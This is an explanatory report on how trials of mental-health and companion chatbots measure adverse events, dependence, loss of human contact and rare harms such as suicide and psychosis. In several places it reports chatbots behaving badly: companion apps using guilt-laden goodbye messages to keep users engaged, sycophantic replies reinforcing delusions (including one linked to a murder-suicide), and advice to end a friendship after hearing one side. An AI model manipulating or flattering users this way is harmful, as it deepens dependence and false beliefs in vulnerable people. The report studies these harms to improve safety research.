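The evidence is mixed on whether people have to feel worse before they get better. In *No pain, no gain revisited*, 69% of patients had at least one negative experience by the middle of therapy. These experiences didn't predict how much their symptoms improved by the end, once the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start. But the paper cites a study of 50 inpatients with chronic depression in which those who reported a temporary worsening were less likely to recover. Both studies are small, and neither shows that distress helps.

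Researchers can answer much of the objection by recording in advance what distress they expect, from which exercise and for how long. If a chatbot guides someone through facing a feared situation, the plan would include an hour of anxiety but not three nights without sleep. Researchers can tell which occurred by asking participants about their distress repeatedly. The trial protocol *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression* uses the Negative Effects Questionnaire at every measurement for this reason.

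Most chatbot conversations don't follow a treatment plan. If someone is more upset after talking to a chatbot about her ex-husband for two hours, the developer can't simply call her distress a necessary stage of treatment.

### What trials should report, and what they do report

The main rules for reporting randomised trials are called CONSORT. Their guidance on harm is in Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*. It replaced a 2004 version that researchers had not applied consistently. Junqueira and colleagues changed 13 items on the old checklist and added three. Several of the items affect how researchers should plan a chatbot trial:

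- State specific aims or hypotheses about harms as well as benefits.
- Define the harms to be measured in full beforehand, including how and when to measure them.
- Explain how any unplanned harms came to light, and how the researchers chose which ones to report.
- Say who didn't know which group participants were in, including the people who assessed harms.
- Describe the statistical methods for comparing harms between groups.

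The third item matters especially for chatbots because developers are unlikely to foresee everything that can go wrong. If researchers find an unexpected problem while reading chat logs, they should report it and say they weren't looking for it. Otherwise readers can't tell whether similar problems may have gone unnoticed.

A report should also give the number of events and the number of people who had them. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues reported 372 events in 98 patients. The same number of events would mean something quite different if 300 of them had happened to ten people.

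Even trials with good reason to be careful often fall short of the new checklist. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials that combined therapy with the drug MDMA against it. The median trial met 50% of the items, and none met more than 70%. Only three had fully defined their outcomes for benefits and harms in advance. Most of the trials came out before the 2022 rules and so could not have followed them, but the idea of defining outcomes in advance is older than those rules.

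Psychotherapy researchers often neglect harm when planning trials. Klatte, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Assessing Adverse Events and Harmful Effects in Psychotherapy Study Protocols*, examined the plans for 115 randomised trials. Of these, 77 explicitly addressed harm and 62 covered serious adverse events, but only 39 covered adverse events in general. A trial whose plan covers only serious events might record a suicide attempt but overlook a divorce. Definitions of serious events were fairly consistent across the plans, but definitions of other adverse events were not.

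### Why "no adverse events" means so little in chatbot studies

Chatbot studies have a worse record. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed 21 studies found by July 2025. None of the studies defined an adverse event, and only two formally monitored adverse events. One of the two was the trial of Woebot's generative version, in which staff checked app messages and session notes. They recorded four events, none of them serious, including a message about being hungover.

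The other was the Therabot trial, in which staff corrected some of the chatbot's replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe those replies as adverse events, but *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another chatbot, cites the trial as having had none. The two papers seem to use different definitions, one covering mistakes by the chatbot and the other only harm to participants, but readers can't be sure because the original researchers gave no definition.

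Other reviews found similar neglect. Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots and marked safety as "not reported" for 13. Only three of the 20 studies in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* mentioned potential harms, all briefly.

A claim of "no adverse events" is therefore often a result of not asking. Suppose 20 people in a chatbot trial have an adverse event, but the researchers rely on participants to contact them, and each of the 20 has only a 5% chance of doing so. The probability that the researchers hear of no events at all is

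0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So more than a third of such trials could truthfully write that nobody had reported an adverse event.

Narrower wording can exclude even more events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that no serious adverse events occurred and that no participants reported feeling worse because of the chatbot. This is mildly reassuring, particularly as therapists could monitor the conversations, but the wording leaves out events that weren't serious and anyone who felt worse and blamed something else.

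Five of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so their results can't show what happens when such people use the chatbots at home.

A more informative report would read: "Every two weeks we asked all 400 participants about 20 kinds of event. In the chatbot group, 31 of 200 people had at least one, and 29 of 200 did in the comparison group." These invented figures look worse than a report of no events, but they would be much better evidence that the chatbot is reasonably safe.

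### Events that are specific to chatbots

Researchers deciding which events to ask about can start with the August 2026 review by Diel and colleagues, which covers 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health and lists 22 types of harm and risk. The list comes from the 32 papers that discuss harm in general terms without collecting data, so it reflects what experts worry about rather than what commonly happens. Researchers could use several of its entries, along with the danger of delayed care that Olisaeloka and colleagues mention, to write questions that the older questionnaires lack.

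| Event | A question for users |
|---|---|
| Reinforced false belief | Have you become surer of something that people close to you think is untrue? |
| Harm from bad advice | Have you done something a chatbot suggested that turned out badly? |
| Delayed care | Have you put off seeing a doctor or therapist because you were using a chatbot? |
| Distress over a lost or altered chatbot | Has a chatbot changed or disappeared in a way that upset you? |

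These questions refer to any chatbot because people in the comparison group may also be using one. To measure delayed care without relying on users to explain the delay, researchers should also ask both groups when they first needed help and when they got it.

Nine of the 32 papers warn about sycophancy, which can make a belief seem to have outside support when the chatbot is only repeating it back. False beliefs are the hardest adverse events to detect by questionnaire, because someone convinced that her colleagues are spying on her won't report this as a false belief. With the participant's consent, researchers could also ask a relative or have a clinician interview her.

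Only one of the 32 papers mentions the danger of a sudden shutdown, but there is some evidence from people who have experienced one. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed down. The users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion with another chatbot. Interviews can't show how common such grief is, but a trial that takes the chatbot away after eight weeks could cause the same distress. Researchers should therefore warn participants beforehand and contact them again a few weeks after access ends.

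The review also mentions that a chatbot might damage a patient's relationship with a human therapist, for instance by giving conflicting advice. Researchers can easily add a question about this for participants who are in therapy.

### Harmed users and bad replies

Many items on Diel and colleagues' list, such as false information, bias and inappropriate replies, are faults in what a chatbot writes that can lead to harm but are not themselves harm to a person. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a test in which HopeBot, a chatbot that screens people for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. This failure was dangerous, but it harmed nobody because the messages were simulated.

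Real users may also ignore a bad reply. Diel and colleagues found that 18 of the 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support tested replies to invented or standardised messages. Such tests can show that a chatbot sometimes gives terrible advice, but not how often people follow it or what happens to them if they do.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that people can get worse without the chatbot ever giving an obviously unsafe reply, as they lose sleep, withdraw from others and organise more and more of their lives around it. Someone reading the log might find only kind and sensible messages.

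Researchers should therefore keep two records. One covers events in people's lives, and the other covers bad replies, including those that staff or a filter stopped in time. Suppose a trial finds 12 dangerous replies. Two of them led to harm, and another 9 users came to harm with no bad reply at all. The number of people harmed is

2 + 9 = 11,

which is close to 12 only by coincidence. If the developer fixed all 12 replies, 9 of the 11 people would still have come to harm.

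Bad chatbot replies are still worth recording because they can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Aviation and hospital safety staff study near misses for the same reason. But counting bad replies as adverse events would bias the comparison between groups, because people on a waiting list don't have the chatbot and so can't receive any.

### A model event form

Staff could fill in a form like this for each event in either group. This example covers the woman who ended her friendship, in the version where the chatbot called her friend toxic.

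| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Ended a ten-year friendship by text message on day 16 |
| How did it come to light? | Answer to the routine questionnaire in week 4 |
| Does the participant see it as unwanted? | Partly: relieved at first, now misses her friend |
| How severe was it (1 to 5)? | 4: still not speaking at the end of the trial |
| Was it a serious adverse event? | No |
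| What does the participant think caused it? | The friend's behaviour |
| Did the researchers expect this kind of event? | Yes: "loss of a close relationship" was on the list |
| What other explanations are there? | The two had argued about money the week before |
| Is there a relevant conversation in the log? | Yes: about two hours earlier, the chatbot advised cutting contact |
| How likely is it that the chatbot caused it (1 to 5)? | 4: most probably related (two independent raters) |
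| Did the chatbot's replies meet the trial's standard? | No: advised ending a relationship after hearing one side, with no sign of danger |
| Classification | Adverse reaction, malpractice effect |
| What did staff do? | Phoned the participant and added the reply to the record of bad replies |

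## Measuring dependence and loss of human contact

Symptom scores can miss both dependence on a chatbot and loss of human contact, so researchers have to measure them separately. Therapists usually work towards the day when a client no longer needs them, and until then they see the client for perhaps an hour a week. A chatbot, by contrast, is available at any hour, and the company that runs it may earn more the longer people use it.

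*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms. On all five, chatbots responded to some goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages made people in a general-population sample stay longer, so they would improve an app's results in a trial that counted continued use as a success.

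Dependence is harmful use that a person finds hard to limit. Dependence and loss of human contact can each occur without the other. One man may lose sleep because he can't stop using the chatbot at night, but see his friends as often as before. Another could stop using it without minding, but has let his friendships lapse because the chatbot takes less effort.

### What the questionnaires cover

The best-known trial to measure dependence is a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They used two questionnaires, each scored from 1 to 5:

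- The craving part of the Affective Dependence Scale is about distress when apart from someone and the feeling of needing them. The researchers replaced the other person with the chatbot.
- The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is about excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of a person's life.

The craving questions can detect a feeling before it causes harm. The questions on problematic use are closer to the definition of dependence, but they rely on people noticing the harm and admitting it.

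After a week with the chatbot, participants averaged 1.45 for craving and 1.20 for problematic use. Most of them must have been at or near the bottom of both scales, which makes averages a poor way to look for harm. If 2% of users went from 1 to 4 and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only

0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points.

Researchers should therefore also count the people with high scores, as they do with deterioration.

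### Ordinary attachment

A high craving score doesn't mean that someone is ill. Psychologists who study attachment expect people to miss those they are attached to and to turn to them when upset. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all the usual signs of attachment. In one study he describes, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, but less than the loss of a pet. Few people would consider grief for a pet an illness. De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can also be beneficial, and that the aim should be to prevent its harmful forms.

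Some questionnaires make it easy to confuse involvement with dependence. The Chatbot Intensity Scale, which researchers have used with Character.AI users, includes the statements "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine" and "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available". Many people could say the same about a harmless habit, such as reading a morning newspaper. The scale measures involvement, so a high score is a reason to ask whether the person has tried and failed to cut down, or has lost sleep, money, work or friends because of the chatbot. If neither is true, it seems wrong to call the person dependent, however fond of the chatbot they are.

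Waiting for obvious damage could mean finding dependence too late. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for an earlier sign, when people want something more but like it less. Addiction researchers see this pattern with drugs and gambling.

Researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal topics or British policy debates.

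In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session, 4 points more. But people with a warm version felt an average of 6 points sadder when their conversations ended than people with a cold one, and this difference in sadness grew over the month.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, but about a quarter would show this pattern by chance if people's ratings drifted up and down at random. Comparing versions of the chatbot gives better evidence. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal topics. The estimate of 23 is only just statistically significant. The pattern is at most a warning sign of dependence,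 since nobody checked whether these people could stop using the chatbot.

The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who did had reported much more sadness at parting than those who did not (65.6 points versus 35.9), so the test seems to measure some attachment. It also measures politeness, since people with the coldest version said goodbye fairly often too. Sixteen percent of them felt worse afterwards.

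### Trials of daily use

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Every week, they measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, craving and problematic use.

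Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused these changes. The trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, only how one way of using it compares with another.

After the researchers adjusted for time spent, text users ended up with slightly higher scores for craving and problematic use than voice users. The adjustment is a problem because the format affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and people with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. A text user who spends six minutes a day is therefore keener than most text users, while a voice user who does so is typical. If keen people are more prone to craving, text will look worse than voice even if the format has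 no effect on craving. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the groups as randomly assigned, without adjusting for anything that happened afterwards.

The analysis also covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The rest dropped out or broke one of the trial's rules, for instance by missing three daily sessions in a row. They could include both people who found the chatbot unpleasant and people who decided they were getting too fond of it. The starting scores for craving come from the end of the first week, so they include any craving that developed during that week.

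*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Both tasks involve typing words alone on a phone or computer, so the comparison removes the effect of having a small daily task. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broad measure of how people feel about their friendships, family and community. But with about 78 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.45 or more.

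Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked people whether they had carried on.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the follow-up | 65 | 65 |
| Used it at all after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still using it | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

This is good evidence that using Replika for ten minutes a day doesn't become a habit for most people. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because people can keep playing Wordle without being ill, and the six people still using Replika might have been enjoying it or struggling to stop. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and people who download Replika because they are lonely may respond differently.

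The trial gave another reason not to rely on users' own opinions of a chatbot's effects. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day), but seeing it as humanlike had no significant link with their scores for social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire missed, or they may have reported one just because they liked Replika.

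Word games are a weak comparison for a chatbot in a study of loneliness. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a person instead. The study randomly assigned 296 students in their first term at university to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student picked at random, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal entry did.

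De Freitas points out that the students in the human group had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend or introduce you to her flatmates. That could explain much of the result, but it is a real advantage of people over chatbots, so the comparison should include it.

Other experiments have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, and De Freitas describes some in which they did so about as much as talking to a stranger. But these experiments measured loneliness around the time of each chat, and the relief didn't build up over a week of daily use. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot. The two sets of results are compatible if chatbots relieve loneliness briefly but don't reduce it over a month.

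### Studies that follow users for a year

Trials of two to four weeks can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for years. They also test only light use. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day, which would be fairly ordinary on Character.AI. The evidence on long and heavy use comes from studies that didn't randomly assign participants.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. In each survey, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or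 advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second result matters most here, but it came from a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection, though feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use.

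The broader measure may change too slowly to show an effect in four months, or the result for isolation may have been due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise caution. The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested whether companionship from chatbots lowers wellbeing by taking the place of people. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person (a correlation-like figure of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

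−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03.

The paper gives −0.02, presumably because of rounding. So someone whose involvement is one standard deviation higher would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of less human contact, which is a tiny difference. The abstract attributes the link between involvement and low wellbeing mainly to reduced contact, but by these figures contact accounts for roughly a quarter of it. The rest of the link was −0.06, which wasn't statistically significant.

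A bigger problem is that the researchers measured human contact only once, in the same survey as the later wellbeing scores, so they couldn't see whether it had fallen. Involvement with chatbots at the first survey had no clear direct link with wellbeing a year later. Later wellbeing was linked to involvement at that time, and the link weakened when the researchers gave more weight to earlier use. This could mean that only recent use matters, but we would also expect it if people having a bad year see less of their friends and talk to chatbots more.

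Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected only for the differences they had measured.

Reddit posts offer a much larger record. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,451 Replika users with similar Reddit users for a year before and after each person's first post in a Replika forum. The Replika users began to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. But people may not have started using Replika when they first posted, and they may have joined the forum because something had gone wrong. Matching people on their past posts can't account for a very recent event, such as the end of a marriage.

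### Heavy use as cause or effect

In nearly all of this research, the heaviest users are doing worst. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for craving and problematic use. This finding is correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the format and topic but let people decide how long to talk.

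An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 people get a chatbot, and we measure loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9. Thirty of them have just been through a break-up and would average 7 without the chatbot. The other 70 would average 4. Heavy use makes anyone 0.5 points less lonely, and light use does nothing. Twenty of the 30 and ten of the 70 become heavy users. The averages are then

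heavy users: (20 × 6.5 + 10 × 3.5) / 30 = 5.5

light users: (10 × 7 + 60 × 4) / 70 ≈ 4.4.

Heavy users are over a point lonelier, although the chatbot helped every one of them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would account only for people who were already lonely, and not for someone who became lonely after a break-up in the second week.

Heavy use could also look harmless or even healthy, because people may use a chatbot more when they have time and energy to spare. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. More intensive use went with higher wellbeing overall, but using chatbots for companionship went with lower wellbeing. Hours of use alone probably don't explain both results.

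Randomising access to a chatbot shows the average effect of offering it, but not whether using it for two hours a day is worse than using it for ten minutes.

To find that out, researchers have to change the amount of use at random. They could give everyone the same chatbot but limit half of them to 15 minutes a day. Or they could send daily reminders to a random half. Suppose the people with reminders average 30 minutes a day and the others 10, and the reminded group ends up 0.1 points lonelier. If the reminders affected loneliness only by increasing use, ten extra minutes a day raise loneliness by about

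0.1 × 10 / 20 = 0.05 points.

This estimate applies only to people who respond to reminders, so it excludes those who already talk to a chatbot late into the night without being reminded.

It would be unethical to assign people to use AI for three hours a night, but researchers can ask heavy users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial in which 306 people gave up AI for a time and 319 served as controls. Those who gave it up became less lonely and interacted more with others. Their working hours didn't change, so they probably didn't make time for this by working less.

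This is better evidence of displacement than any of the year-long surveys. But participants gave up AI for every purpose, including work, so the result may have little to do with emotional support. Some of the extra interaction could have come from asking colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Participants also knew what they were giving up, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. A trial that removed only emotional conversations would be more informative, though the restriction would be harder to enforce.

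### What a trial should record

Researchers should measure human contact in hours, in every group, both before and during the trial. Zhang and colleagues asked how much time a day people had spent with others in person over the past week, with six possible answers from "less than 10 minutes" to "more than 3 hours". The question is quick to answer, but it leaves out phone calls, such as a weekly call to a daughter abroad, and someone who drops from eight hours a day to four will give the same answer both times. A short diary on a few random days would be more accurate.

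Hours with a chatbot shouldn't all be counted as hours lost with people. Suppose people with a chatbot use it for 7 hours a week and spend 1.5 fewer hours with other people than the comparison group does. Then about a fifth of the chatbot time (1.5 / 7 ≈ 21%) has replaced human contact, and the rest has replaced television, sleep or something else. Lost sleep would be worth recording too.

Hours of social contact don't measure whether people seek help from others. A woman who used to call her sister in a crisis may still see her every Sunday but no longer confide in her. A trial should therefore record appointments with doctors and therapists, and also ask participants whether they told anyone about their most serious problem that month.

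Researchers can plan a break of a few days in the middle of the trial to see how people react to losing access to the chatbot, with advance warning and a way to get help. They can ask how much people missed the chatbot, whether they switched to another one, and whether their sleep or work suffered. A comparison group should give up something else it enjoys, such as a favourite game, since most people mind losing a pleasant habit.

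The most useful measurement is taken a month or more after people stop using the chatbot. These invented loneliness scores, on the scale from 3 to 9, are for three chatbots that look equally good while people are using them.

| | Start | Week 8, still using it | One month after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Chatbot A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chatbot B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
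| Chatbot C | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

Chatbot A's users kept their gains, perhaps because they made friends. Chatbot B gave relief only while people used it, and its users ended up no better off than people without a chatbot. Chatbot C's users ended up lonelier than if they had never had it. Their friendships may have lapsed while they were using it, but the loneliness could also be short-lived grief over losing the chatbot, so researchers should measure again after three months.

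### People who have nobody

Some people may have no human contact to lose. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of online discussions, quotes a user with nobody to talk to who wrote that "c.ai has become the only social interaction I get on a daily basis". A housebound widower can't be told to text a random first-year student. If he would otherwise have nobody to talk to, a chatbot that makes him feel better for an hour each evening is worth having, even if the relief never lasts until morning.

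This argument weakens some of the evidence above. The students in the peer trial had just arrived at a university full of people their own age who were also looking for friends, so an evening with Sam could easily have replaced a chance to make one. The researchers also supplied the human peer. Outside a trial, a lonely person's choice is often between a chatbot and a journal, and Sam did no worse than journaling.

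Two surveys give reasons for doubt, though. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 survey of Character.AI users found that people with fewer close relationships were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, as we would expect if they were making up for missing relationships. But it found no evidence that companionship use weakened the link between having few relationships and low wellbeing. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those with closer bonds to their AI felt much more cared for by it, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness. Both surveys measured people at a single point in time, so neither can show how these people would have fared without a chatbot.

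People who have no human contact now may also gain some later. Someone who has just moved to a new city might join a choir if her evenings are empty, but not if a chatbot fills them. A trial that counts lost hours of human contact would miss this harm, because she had none to lose. It would appear only as a smaller gain than in the comparison group, perhaps after many months. A different risk for the housebound man is a chatbot that acts hurt when he tries to leave. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible to this, because they have nobody else to look after.

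Researchers could settle much of this by recruiting people who have less than, say, an hour of human contact a week and randomly assigning them to a chatbot, a weekly call from a volunteer, both or neither. If the chatbot group were less lonely after a year than the group with neither, and had made as many new contacts, the case for giving chatbots to isolated people would be strong. If the volunteer's call helped much more than the chatbot, a health service would have to decide whether to pay for it.

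## Detecting rare and severe harms

Loneliness and craving are common enough for a trial with a few hundred people to measure. Suicide, psychosis (losing touch with reality, often with delusions) and mania (extreme energy and confidence, with little sleep and reckless decisions) are much rarer, so the chatbot trials so far had almost no chance of detecting an increase in them. Researchers have to look for these harms in case reports, company data, medical records and conversations with simulated patients.

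### Why trials miss the worst outcomes

Suppose a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in a proportion p of its users. The probability that none of the n users in a trial has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no episodes, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for p. The answer is very close to 3/n, so they call this the rule of three.

Therabot's trial gave the chatbot to 106 people. If no one in a group of that size has a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as

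3 / 106 ≈ 2.8%,

or one user in 35. Larger groups narrow the range, but slowly.

| People with the chatbot, none of whom had the event | Highest rate compatible with this |
|---|---|
| 106 | 2.8% (1 in 35) |
| 330 | 0.9% (1 in 110) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% (1 in 333) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

The last row also shows how many users researchers need to see a rare event. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, they need 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

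A single case wouldn't prove much, because people also become psychotic or suicidal without chatbots. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in the comparison group attempt suicide during a trial, and 2 in 1,000 in the chatbot group. Researchers would need about 23,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this doubling, by the formula used earlier for deterioration. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 per group.

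Even a huge trial will miss a harm if it leaves out the people at risk. The Ash pilot, for example, excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts or a psychotic disorder. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are prone to psychosis, and it triggers an episode in one in 200 of them and in nobody else. The rate among all users is

0.02 × 1/200 = 1 in 10,000.

A trial that enrolled only these people would need 600 participants for a 95% chance of at least one extra episode, whereas a trial that excluded them would find none even with a million participants.

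Researchers exclude people at risk from trials to protect them, and ethics committees often insist on it. But many of these people already use chatbots at home without supervision, so a trial with clinicians on call might well be safer for them. However, clinicians who step in will prevent some of the harm the trial is meant to detect.

Trials are also short. If 106 people have access to a chatbot for eight weeks, they accumulate about 16 person-years of use. A chatbot's 10 million regular users accumulate that much in less than a minute.

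### Case reports and lawsuits

A case report can show that a harm is possible and suggest how it happens. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* summarises news coverage of several deaths. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. That August, a 56-year-old former technology worker killed his mother and then himself. In conversations he posted online, ChatGPT appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him.

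Chat logs make these cases more informative than most reports of harm in psychotherapy, because they record what the chatbot wrote and when. But they don't show what the person would have done without it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them or nobody at all.

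Clinicians who know a patient well can weigh the possible causes, but they often conclude that several contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot seemed to confirm. The clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

Lawsuits can reveal logs that would otherwise stay private. But the family's lawyers and the company's lawyers each choose what to emphasise, and a settlement can end the case before a court decides what caused the death.

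None of this evidence shows how often chatbots cause harm. A death linked to a chatbot reaches the news only if someone finds the conversations and is willing to talk about them. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, and few would make the news. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites users who credit chatbots with reducing their suicidal thoughts. Two of the researchers have also seen patients in British clinics whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed to involve a chatbot, but the paper cautions that cause is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports.

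According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center saw seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated on violent felony charges. That proportion can't be converted into a risk for chatbot users because it covers only people facing such charges whom one psychiatrist evaluated.

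*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) includes an expert commentary (case 21) and a review of other research (case 22) among its numbered cases, so the total is not a count of patients. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and concludes that reports of it can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

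Case reports have sometimes come close to proving cause. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects partly because the limb defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare, so a handful of cases among mothers who had taken the drug was alarming. Suicide and psychosis are far more common, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so many users would die by suicide or develop psychosis even if chatbots were harmless.

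### Signs of distress in company data

AI companies can see far more conversations than any researcher. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for the users active in a given week:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
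| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million by December 2025. Of those users, 0.15% is almost 1.3 million people a week, and 0.07% is about 600,000.

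These are counts of people who seem to be in distress, and most of them may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. The figures therefore don't show whether ChatGPT makes suicidal people worse, helps them or makes no difference. They do show that a very large number of people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, so even a small effect on each would matter.

The weekly figures also can't be turned into yearly ones without knowing how often the same people reappear. If the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, 0.15% of users do so in a year. If they are different people each week, it is

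52 × 0.15% = 7.8%.

False alarms add more uncertainty. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It flags about 1,500 users, or 0.15%, and nearly half of them are false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

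The same post reports that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is good news if the standards are right. But the 65% reduction is in what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI gives no figures for what happened to the users.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Americans who seek support.

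| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
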